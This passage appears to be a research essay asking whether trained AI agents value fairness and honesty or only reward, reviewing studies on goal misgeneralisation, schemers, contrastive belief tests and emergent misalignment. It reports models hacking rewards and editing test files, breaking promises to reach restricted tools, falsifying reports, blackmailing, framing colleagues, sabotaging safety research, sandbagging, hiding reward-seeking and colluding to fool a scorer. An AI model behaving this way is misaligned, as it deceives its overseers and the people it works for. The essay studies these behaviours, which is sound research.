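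The third assumption is also doubtful. The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" avoided lava because its designers had built it to treat the reward function as evidence about what they wanted. A language model may acquire a similar bias from text, in which people usually give rewards for something. It is unclear whether that bias would be strong enough, or would survive long training on rewards that a model can get by cheating.

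Even an agent that doesn't want reward may interfere with it. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want to control its reward button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. So an agent taking control of its reward wouldn't by itself show that it wanted reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

A trained agent may learn neither the designers' goal nor a desire for reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

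Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers didn't intend. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but in the training levels the coin was always at the end wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often.

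The agent may have wanted reward even though it ran past the coin, which would have given it some. An agent that wanted reward and had learned from the same levels could easily have believed that reaching the wall produced it, and so would also have run past the coin. Or the agent may have wanted nothing and simply learned to move right. Its behaviour in the new levels counts against a desire for the coin, but leaves both of these explanations open.

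The same difficulty arises for fairness. Suppose three language models learn to divide money between people, and a grader rewards them for even splits:

- The first wants the split to be fair.
- The second wants the reward.
- The third wants the reward only as a means. It expects developers to deploy a model that scores well, and once deployed it plans to steer money to a cause of its own.

If all three models understand the grader, they make the same divisions throughout training and earn the same rewards, so we couldn't tell from the full training record which model we had.

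*Fitness-Seekers* briefly mentions another possibility that seems especially relevant to moral training. A model might think of itself as a helpful assistant, but training has distorted its idea of what users want to match whatever earns reward. Similarly, a model could sincerely want to be fair but have learned to think that a fair split is whatever the grader approves. It would act much like the second model, but it might change its behaviour if someone convinced it that the grader was wrong about fairness, whereas the second model would have no reason to care.

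### What could favour one motive over another?

The training record in the example doesn't distinguish between these motives, but grader errors might. Most real training records contain such errors, and a model that wants fairness will sometimes lose reward because a grader marks its correct answer as wrong.

We can see how much this matters by applying the policy-gradient update to a model's thoughts. Suppose that before each division, the model asks itself either what would be fair or what the grader will approve. It asks about the grader with probability q. Asking about the grader always earns a reward of 1. Asking about fairness earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, where the grader is mistaken. If we let θ control the choice between the two questions, its average change after each case is

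η × q × (1 − q) × (1 − 0.9)

This is positive, so training will gradually make the model more likely to use the question about the grader. If the grader never made a mistake, the last factor would be 1 − 1 = 0, and training would on average favour neither question, so it would select neither for nor against a concern with fairness.

The change also depends on the starting value of q. If the model never thinks about graders, q is 0 and nothing changes, which is roughly the situation Turner had in mind. If q is 0.01, the habit grows about 25 times more slowly than at 0.5. Real networks don't choose between two separate thoughts like this, but the example shows why both the grader's accuracy and the model's prior knowledge affect the result.

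In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research developed a more general account of selection, the behavioral selection model. It concerns which "cognitive patterns" inside an AI would influence its behavior during training in ways that cause training to keep them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by Mallen, describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely connected with being selected. Schemers want to be selected so that they can later gain power for some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as flattering users or making particular tests pass, that together happen to produce high scores.

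Mallen argues that the three can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. An AI that flatters users because of a narrow habit is unlikely to devise a new way of getting reward, but a capable fitness-seeker would have a reason to look for one.

An AI that "wants reward" could have one of several motives. *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes wanting reward over a whole training episode, wanting a high return on the current action, and wanting influence over how the AI behaves once it is in use. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, the first two motives lead to the same behavior. Other details of training can separate these motives, such as the limit many methods place on how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually about 20%.

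Suppose such a limit applies to the proposer with a 0.5 chance of offering five, so that no single reward can raise the chance of the action just taken above 0.6. A certain reward of 5 raises an action's chance by 0.06, as before. A gamble with a 10% chance of 100 has an expected reward of 10, but it can raise the action's chance by at most 0.1 once in ten tries, or 0.01 on average. An agent that wanted reward would gamble, but training would reinforce the safe action about six times as strongly. Training would therefore favour a desire for reinforcement over a desire for reward.

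Simplicity is the second reason training might produce an agent that wants reward. Redwood Research argues that wanting reward is a single goal that applies to every task, and training may strengthen a widely applicable pattern more than several narrow ones. But acting on a simple goal can still require a lot of knowledge. To get reward for fair divisions, a model has to work out what the grader will count as fair, which may take nearly as much understanding of fairness as wanting to be fair does. The simplicity of the goal could then make only a small difference.

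Simplicity has also played a large part in the debate about schemers. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines it and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to score well in training, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than to have the intended goal. This is a weak argument for scheming on its own, because training doesn't pick goals at random. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about why it should cooperate for now, which counts against scheming, though Carlsmith is unsure how much.

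Redwood Research's essay puts more weight on the extra reasoning. A schemer needs some way to remember that reward is only a means, and to give it up when it stops being useful. If training never uses that ability, it may fade and leave an AI that simply wants reward or influence. A means would then have become an end, as in the sailor's longing for the sea. The essay concedes that an influence-seeker's readiness to sacrifice reward might fade in the same way, since training may never use that either.

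The third candidate is what the model already knows. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that language models have to understand helpfulness and honesty very early, because they learn from so much human writing. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but having the concept early makes later training more likely to build a motive around it. We might expect the same of fairness. However, the model is also familiar with reward and grading by then, so its prior knowledge makes it easier to learn to care about either fairness or the grader. Which of these it learns more easily could depend on which it tends to think about when rewards begin, as in the example with q.

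Turner and Redwood Research therefore disagree more about which influence is strongest than about the mechanism. Turner expects the concerns that training instils first, such as the robot's concern with rubbish, to resist replacement. Redwood Research expects strong selection to favour motives closer to reward, though its essay says this is far from certain and some training techniques may let well-meaning models score nearly as well. The essay also warns that developers who train away visible reward-seeking may end up with a model that hides it.

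Mallen thinks his own model leaves out an AI's reflection on its motives, which might be the dominant cause of those motives. *Fitness-Seekers* predicts that a desire for reward would be unstable under reflection, partly because it's hard to say what reward would mean once an AI has full control of the process that supplies it. Fairness doesn't have that problem, since people still have claims on one another when nobody is evaluating their behavior. But *Fitness-Seekers* also predicts that even a weak long-term goal could win out over a desire for immediate reward, because an agent with plans for the future has more reason to preserve its motives, and such a goal would not necessarily be moral.

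## How can we tell whether an agent values fairness or only what is rewarded?

As long as the grader rewards even splits, an agent that values fairness, one that seeks reward and one that splits evenly out of habit will all make the same offers. To tell them apart, we need cases where the fair offer differs from the one that earns the most reward. We can create these by changing either the morally relevant facts or what the agent believes the grader rewards, while keeping the other the same.

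Suppose a proposer has learned to divide ten units that nobody earned, and its grader rewards even splits. We could now convince it that the grader rewards giving everything away, or that the responder produced all ten units by its own work, or both. We should expect these offers:

| Who produced the units | What the proposer thinks the grader rewards | Offer if it values fairness | Offer if it wants reward | Offer if it has a habit |
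|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody | Giving everything away | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The responder | Even split | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The responder | Giving everything away | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Training covered only the first row, where all the offers are the same. If we change only the belief about the grader, we can identify the proposer that wants reward, but fairness and habit still look alike. If we change only who produced the units, we can identify the proposer that values fairness, but the other two look alike. So we need both changes. (A proposer that cares about equal shares, whoever did the work, would also offer five in every row. We could give it twelve units to divide, since a habit of offering five wouldn't lead it to offer six.)

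As with the grandson and his grandmother, the test should change the proposer's belief about the reward and not just the reward, because further training could remove a concern for fairness that the proposer already had.

Agents may also have mixed motives. Someone can value fairness and still accept an unfair split if the bribe is large enough. The test therefore measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on fairness and how strongly they depend on reward.

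### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

Developmental psychologists have put a similar test to children since the 1970s. Elliot Turiel and others have asked children whether it would be all right to hit someone if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it, which changes the authority's attitude but not the harm. They ask the same about breaking a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that even preschool children tend to think hitting would still be wrong without a rule, but are more willing to accept breaches of convention.

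If a child thinks hitting is wrong even when the teacher allows it, her judgement isn't just a prediction of what the teacher will punish. Turiel concluded that children understand morality, which concerns harm, justice and rights, as separate from convention.

Other researchers dispute how clearly people separate moral rules from conventional ones. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that many people in Brazil and the United States condemned offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, even if another country's customs allowed them. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that judgments of some harmful acts did depend on law and custom. People were more willing to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and customary, than if it happened today. Paulo Sousa and colleagues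 replied in 2009 that people do condemn harm regardless of authority when they also see it as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. This preserves much of Turiel's view, but it means that an experimenter can't classify an answer as moral or conventional without knowing how the person understood the case.

People can also give answers they hope will impress the experimenter. In 1995, James Blair gave the test to psychopathic offenders and found that they failed to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as wrong even when authorities allowed them. Blair suggested they were trying to show that they had learned society's rules. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version designed to prevent such strategic answers, and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance.

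A language model has even more opportunity to answer strategically. It has read a lot about hitting and school rules, and its training has rewarded answers that people approve of. If it says that hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission, it shows that it knows the difference between moral wrongs and broken school rules. But the grader is the authority that matters for its motives, and the question only removes the teacher's disapproval. We would learn more from what the model does when being fair or honest puts it at a disadvantage.

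### Crossing a desert to help

Psychologists can't ask animals about their motives, so they measure how much effort an animal will make for a reward. For example, a rat might have to press a lever twice for its first piece of food, then four times, then eight, until it gives up. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, adapted this idea to study helping in learning agents.

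Mao and colleagues start with a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If he stops as soon as his date leaves, he probably wasn't there for the charity. If he continues, he may care about the charity, or he may just not respond much to costs. They therefore propose two criteria for judging one agent's behaviour more moral than another's. The more moral agent's moral behaviour should change less as costs rise, but that agent should still respond sensibly to costs when nothing moral is at stake.

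In their simulated world, a tall agent and a short agent gather red and yellow fruit from trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit and digest both kinds, but can't see the difference between them. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs. It can show the tall agent which fruit it wants by trying to pick that fruit. The researchers counted an act of helping whenever the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked the fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

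To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers put a desert between the red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can't eat while crossing it, so a wider desert means more lost meals. During training, the desert was up to 15 squares wide. The researchers then stopped updating the agents' networks and tested them with deserts up to 20 squares wide. The agents could still adjust to each new desert because their networks included a memory.

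The tall agent's reward was the fruit it ate minus a penalty for being ahead of the short agent, the "guilt" term from Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents. Three tall agents had different values of β, the weight on this penalty:

| Agent | β | Helping as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | Consistently helped more than B |
| B | 0.5 | Helped less than A |
| C | 0.25 | Stopped helping once costs increased |

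All of this concerns the first criterion. Mao and colleagues didn't test the second, which would require a morally neutral task with rising penalties, so they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. An agent might keep crossing the desert only because its behaviour is inflexible. They also think that if they removed the short agent, the tall agents would probably not understand the difference and would keep behaving the same way.

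There is a further problem, which a neutral task wouldn't solve. Suppose, in a simplified version of the game, that the tall agent is well ahead and can give up c fruit to get the short agent one. This costs it c but reduces its lead by c + 1, so helping increases its reward if

β(c + 1) > c, or c < β/(1 − β)

The most it would give up is 3 fruit if β is 0.75, 1 if β is 0.5, and a third of a fruit if β is 0.25. An agent that wanted nothing except reward would therefore rank in the same order as A, B and C. It would also pass the second criterion, because crossing a desert for a morally neutral purpose wouldn't reduce any penalty, and it would abandon the trip as soon as it stopped being worthwhile.

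So the test can show that something matters more to the tall agent than the fruit it loses, but not whether that is the short agent's hunger or the tall agent's own total reward. To find out which, the researchers would have to make the tall agent believe that helping no longer brought reward. These agents probably have no beliefs about whether helping brings reward, but a language model might.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

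In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what language models believed about their grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

To give the model beliefs about the grader's preferences, the researchers trained it further on about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, including news articles, memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief is true. The documents never show an AI acting on the grader's preferences, because the model might then just copy what it had read. The researchers didn't describe the preferences in the prompt because the model might not have believed the description, or might have guessed that it was in a test.

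Changing an agent's belief about what is rewarded isn't enough to show what it values, because its other beliefs may change too. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and starts using them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer single quotes too. A similar problem arose in an early experiment, in which researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

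They therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotes and the leadership prefers double quotes, while the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = (rate of single quotes if the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes if the leadership prefers them)

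If the rates are 90% and 10%, the gap is 80 points and the model is following the grader. If they are 10% and 90%, the gap is −80 points and the model is following the leadership. A model that ignores both might use single quotes 70% of the time in either copy, for a gap of 0.

The two sets of documents also need to be similar in size, or the model may follow whichever preference has more text about it. An earlier experiment by Anthropic used opposing sets of documents about reward hacking, but one set was about 60% larger than the other. Højmark and colleagues matched their two sets almost exactly in number of documents and total length.

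The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. These came from a run that used reinforcement learning to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was set against the leadership, users or an invented European law. When two of these other authorities were set against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

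### Keeping a promise when the grader doesn't care

Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers also tried honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only by using a restricted tool. To obtain the access it needed, it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It broke its promise in the following share of cases:

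| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, which the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on its code, called its own plan deception, made the promise and used the tool. In a second experiment, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

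A model that valued honesty for its own sake should keep its promise about equally often whatever the grader rewards, but the late checkpoint didn't. The copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had learned that its developers wanted the task finished. Anyone who had seen only that copy might have thought it admirably honest. The results don't rule out a weak concern for honesty that the prospect of reward usually outweighed, but any such concern clearly had much less influence than the grader did.

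We can't infer that the early checkpoint valued honesty either. Its choices depended less on what the grader rewarded, but it still broke many of its promises. It might have cared more about finishing the task than about honesty or reward.

The experiment changed only the model's beliefs about what others wanted. A preference for the leadership over the grader wouldn't be enough to show moral concern, since the model might just want to please another authority. The researchers could also change the moral facts by having the supervisor release the model from its promise. A model that cares about promises should then be willing to use the tool, while one that has only learned to avoid restricted tools might still avoid it.

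### Does the method measure what it should?

Before measuring the o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models whose motives they thought they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measurements correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users.

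The researchers blame this on that version's training, which was the least successful of the three, and note that it still favoured users more than the original model did. Their explanation is plausible, but the check would be more convincing if they had decided beforehand what would count as a failure of the method.

A second check used models that others had trained. Redwood Research had rewarded a version of gpt-oss-120b for passing programming tests, and the model had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Its average gap in favour of the grader, measured on a single choice of coding style, was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training raised Kimi K2.5's gap from 2 to 15 points.

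Training the model to cheat by editing test files seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to do what graders prefer. The model became more likely to adopt a coding style after learning from documents that the grader preferred it. A habit of editing test files wouldn't explain this change, since the documents never mentioned the cheating.

The promise-breaking result is harder to interpret because of how often the models broke their promises beforehand. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents. The late checkpoint had already been breaking its promise close to 87% of the time, so the documents in which the grader rewards finishing made little difference, while those in which the grader rewards honesty reduced the rate to 9%. The late checkpoint therefore went from dishonest to honest in this situation when it learned that the grader rewarded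 honesty, and the result doesn't show that learning about a ruthless grader made an honest model dishonest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made the models more likely to consider honesty. This could explain why the early checkpoint's rate fell in both copies, but it doesn't easily explain the 78-point difference between the late checkpoint's two copies.

The upward trend may also have occurred because later checkpoints remember the documents better while they work, and they did mention the documents more often. The researchers repeated the analysis of coding style using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled someone's preference, and the gap still grew. This evidence is thin, though, because on ten of the 14 tests at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition.

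Training on false documents may also have unintended effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the paper, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model sometimes did badly, but because it believed that it had already lost the abilities and wasn't clever enough to do well. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have misjudged its motive.

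The upward trend also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. It shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but we don't know how often this happens or whether safety training would have reversed it.

### Models that recognise the test

A reward-seeker that realises it is being tested for reward-seeking has a reason to hide it. When Højmark and colleagues used a prompt that described a conflict between users and the grader, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward this. Its answer would look like loyalty to users even though it was trying to please a grader.

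When the prompt described the conflict, both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one didn't consistently favour it more. The size of the gap also depended on which part of the prompt described the conflict. The researchers conclude that this method, which takes fewer resources, can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much there is.

Their case for trusting the documents over the prompts is partly circular. They expected reward-seeking to grow with training, and they reject the prompts partly because the prompts didn't show that growth. Their better reasons are that the late checkpoint reasoned more about whether and how someone was evaluating it, and was generally less responsive to instructions in prompts, which could have reduced its gap. Still, because the two methods disagree, we should be less confident in the trend than if both had shown it.

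Using the documents removes an obvious clue, since the prompt no longer mentions a conflict. But a more capable model might detect that a belief it acquired from false documents is inconsistent with its other beliefs. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method will work on future models, and they had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results. Finding no gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method failed.

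### Reward as an end or as a means

Even if we could measure the grader's influence on a model perfectly, we wouldn't know why the model seeks the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or only as a means to something else, like the model that planned to steer money to its own cause. Either kind of model would change its coding style or break a promise if it thought the grader would reward that.

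In their follow-up, the researchers say that all their results fit either explanation, although they think current models probably want to please graders without an ulterior motive. They suggest testing this by changing what a model believes about the grader's power. Suppose one copy of a model believes that its scores decide whether developers will deploy it, and another believes that the developers delete the scores unread. Both copies should pursue high scores if the model wants them for their own sake, but only the first should if the model wants them in order to be deployed.

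This would be harder than the experiments on coding style, because the researchers would have to guess the model's further goal. A model whose goal was to avoid changes to its values might not care about deployment, and would keep seeking high scores unless it also believed the scores had no effect on its training.

We could use the same test on fairness. A model might divide money fairly because it expects people to trust it with more money later. If it stops dividing money fairly when it learns that nobody will find out how it did so, it probably valued fairness as a means, even if it did not care about a grader.

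### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for motives in what a model writes while it works. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises a study of the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July. The investigators, from Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and found that they had worked together for days to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. But models don't always write down what influences them. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In about 5% of the episodes sampled, a monitor of the model's internal activity still detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was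 aware of a grader.

An agent can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it, just as a student may know that her essay will be marked and still write what she believes. To test whether this awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers can weaken the pattern of activity that represents the grader. When Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in its training tasks. Anthropic reported that the effects were mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's moral choices depended on the grader.

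We could apply the same method to a model that divides money fairly. If the model makes fair offers only to please a grader, weakening its representation of the grader should change the offers, as long as its other abilities stay intact. If it values fairness, the offers should stay the same.

Weakening the model's representation of fairness would be a less useful test. A model that only wants reward from a grader of fairness still has to work out what is fair, so its offers would change too. It could represent fairness without caring about it, just as a swindler can understand his victims without caring about them.

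These methods also need testing on models whose motives researchers already know. Anthropic has trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden objective, partly by giving it documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. The objective is difficult to discover from the model's answers alone, which makes the model a good test for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. If a method can find this objective, we have some reason to trust it on models whose motives we don't know, though not conclusive reason, because an objective that researchers installed may be easier to find than one that a model acquired in ordinary training.

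## Which training makes a language model's moral evaluations carry over to new cases?

Developers can train a language model on only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet. If they reward it for dividing money fairly, they may hope that it will also be fair when it marks essays or ranks job applicants, but the reward covers only dividing money. Some of the best evidence about what carries over comes from cases where researchers rewarded models for one kind of cheating and the models began to behave badly in general.

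### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through documents it trained on, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it started doing things the tasks had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage safety research. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

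The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it largely didn't misbehave in other ways.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another AI tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the other two, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system to monitor it, or frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules and so gain a larger role.

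Without the remedy, the models that learned to cheat ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Their scores rose as the cheating began, while runs where the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that never learned to.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results in March 2026 when it trained openly available models from the Olmo and gpt-oss families. Many of the models learned to cheat, but misalignment rose unevenly and mostly on the tests about the monitoring system and the colleague. One model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, but its average rate of misalignment across all the tests was only 12.8%. As Jose and Stastny note, the team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. This is weak evidence against the remedy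 because there was little misalignment to prevent. The uneven results do suggest that the spread of misalignment depends on the model and the details of its training.

### Why permission makes a difference

The model learned to do the same thing for the same reward whether or not it had permission, but it became misaligned only when it didn't. So the meaning of the rewarded act seems to matter as well as the reward. The cleaning company's robot and the civic agent learned the same things from the same numbers because neither received any description of its reward. A language model reads a description of its task, and that description can change what a training update strengthens.

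Suppose a model can respond as either of two characters, a cheat with a weight of 1% or an obliging assistant with a weight of 99%. The cheat cheats on 90% of tasks whatever the prompt says. The assistant cheats on 1% of tasks without permission and on 90% with it. If a single number θ sets the cheat's weight, the policy-gradient update after a rewarded act of cheating changes θ by

η × G × (the cheat's share of all cheating − the cheat's weight)

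Without permission, the cheat contributes 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the probability of cheating and the assistant contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the cheat's share is about 48%. The update to the cheat's weight is η × G × (0.48 − 0.01), so its weight grows. With permission, both characters cheat equally often, so the cheat's share is 1%, the same as its weight, and the update is zero. Rewarding permitted cheating therefore makes cheating more likely when someone permits it, but doesn't strengthen the character who would also frame a colleague.

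Real models don't contain two separate characters, and Jose and Stastny's results complicate that account. Instead of giving permission in the prompt, they first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. The model seemed convinced, as it described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. If permission works only by making cheating normal for a well-behaved assistant, these documents should have worked too.

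The documents increased misalignment. After the same reinforcement learning, the four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every model that had received no remedy. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores out of nine would have been 1 in 126. The documents also raised misalignment somewhat before any reinforcement learning, mainly on the blackmail test. Jose and Stastny suspect that a model's original training on human text firmly connects cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed the model's statements about cheating without breaking this connection, and may even have strengthened it.

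Documents could create a new connection, though. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 19,000 documents which said that AIs that hack their rewards tend to favour consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge acts by their results. They then rewarded the model for cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards it gave consequentialist reasons much more often, although the reinforcement learning had contained no ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor the rewards for cheating alone had this effect. Rewarding cheating changed the model's moral reasoning because the model had learned from the documents to associate the two.

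### Prevention that depends on the prompt

Inoculation may also hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers and uses no reward. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

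Inoculated models had a similar weakness. They behaved well on standard tests, but a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could make them misbehave in ways worse than anything in their training, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the models trained on their own answers or when the examples included reasoning. These conditions are closer to those of MacDiarmid's reinforcement learning.

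Imitation of a character explains more of what spreads in these experiments than better prediction of what graders want. The programming graders never rewarded anything like framing a colleague, so predicting them doesn't easily explain why a model would do it. Permission to cheat changes what kind of character would cheat, and a mention of fishing can lead the model to imitate a character who poisons people. A value of the model's own should depend less on such cues. Researchers could test this by keeping the stakes of a situation the same while changing the character that the prompt suggests, for instance by giving the AI a different name. But an imitation that survived every such change would be hard to tell from a value by behaviour alone.

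### Rewarding good conduct

Good conduct may spread to new cases if bad conduct can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI, on its own models, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with invented conversations that called for one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and the model was rewarded for meeting them. They trained a comparison model for just as long on only the usual data.

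The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. It also did better on new conversations about each of the seven traits that the researchers tested directly, including fairness. But the training combined all 15 traits, and the outside tests mainly covered topics such as deception, reward hacking and health advice, so the experiment gives little evidence about how far training on fairness alone would carry over.

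A second experiment is better evidence that conduct transfers between subjects. The researchers used only conversations about health for the special 5%, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A conversation about medication doesn't resemble those tasks on the surface, although both call for admitting what one can't do.

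To check whether the conversations or the rewards had caused the improvement, the researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on the reward, as it did in the experiments on cheating.

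Jagadeesh and colleagues think training strengthens a persona, a character with lasting traits that the model expresses in many situations. Greater caution explains part of the result, because refusals on the tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But in cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The possibility that the model learned what graders like is harder to rule out. The criteria for the training conversations favour an assistant that admits uncertainty and declines to invent evidence, and many of the outside tests measure the same qualities. A model could learn to show these qualities everywhere because they earn good marks. As a partial check, the researchers looked at 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests. The new model did better on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was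 3.6 points. This makes it less plausible that the model behaves well only in obvious tests, but a model trained to seek reward may produce what graders like whether or not it classifies a conversation as a test.

A stronger control would give copies of each model opposite beliefs about what graders want, as Højmark and colleagues did to measure reward-seeking. One copy would learn that graders want even-handed advice, and the other that they want advice that favors the user. If the special training made the model value fairness, its copies should give similar advice, and their answers should differ less than those of the comparison model's copies. To test for fairness in particular, researchers would also have to vary what each person deserves.

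To test whether the traits would also survive bad training, the researchers fine-tuned the new model and an earlier model to give harmful medical advice. The earlier model's score on general questions about alignment fell by 0.46, and the new model's fell by 0.07. However, the earlier model had not had the reinforcement learning, so, as the researchers note, long training of any kind might have made the new model harder to change.

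### Training on reasons

Rewarding a model for answers that meet a criterion doesn't necessarily teach it why the criterion matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on right actions with training on the reasons for them. This, too, is a developer's report on its own models, in this case Anthropic's Claude.

Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time in invented scenarios where an AI agent could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Researchers fine-tuned the model on similar scenarios in which an assistant did not act unethically. For another version of these examples, they instructed the assistant that wrote the answers to consider things like honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. The answers in this version explained why the unethical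 act would be wrong.

A third set of examples contained no agents with unethical opportunities. Instead, a user who could get something reasonable by breaking a norm asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The results were as follows, with the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

| Extra training examples | Tokens | Unethical actions |
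|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Assistant acts rightly | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant acts rightly and reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
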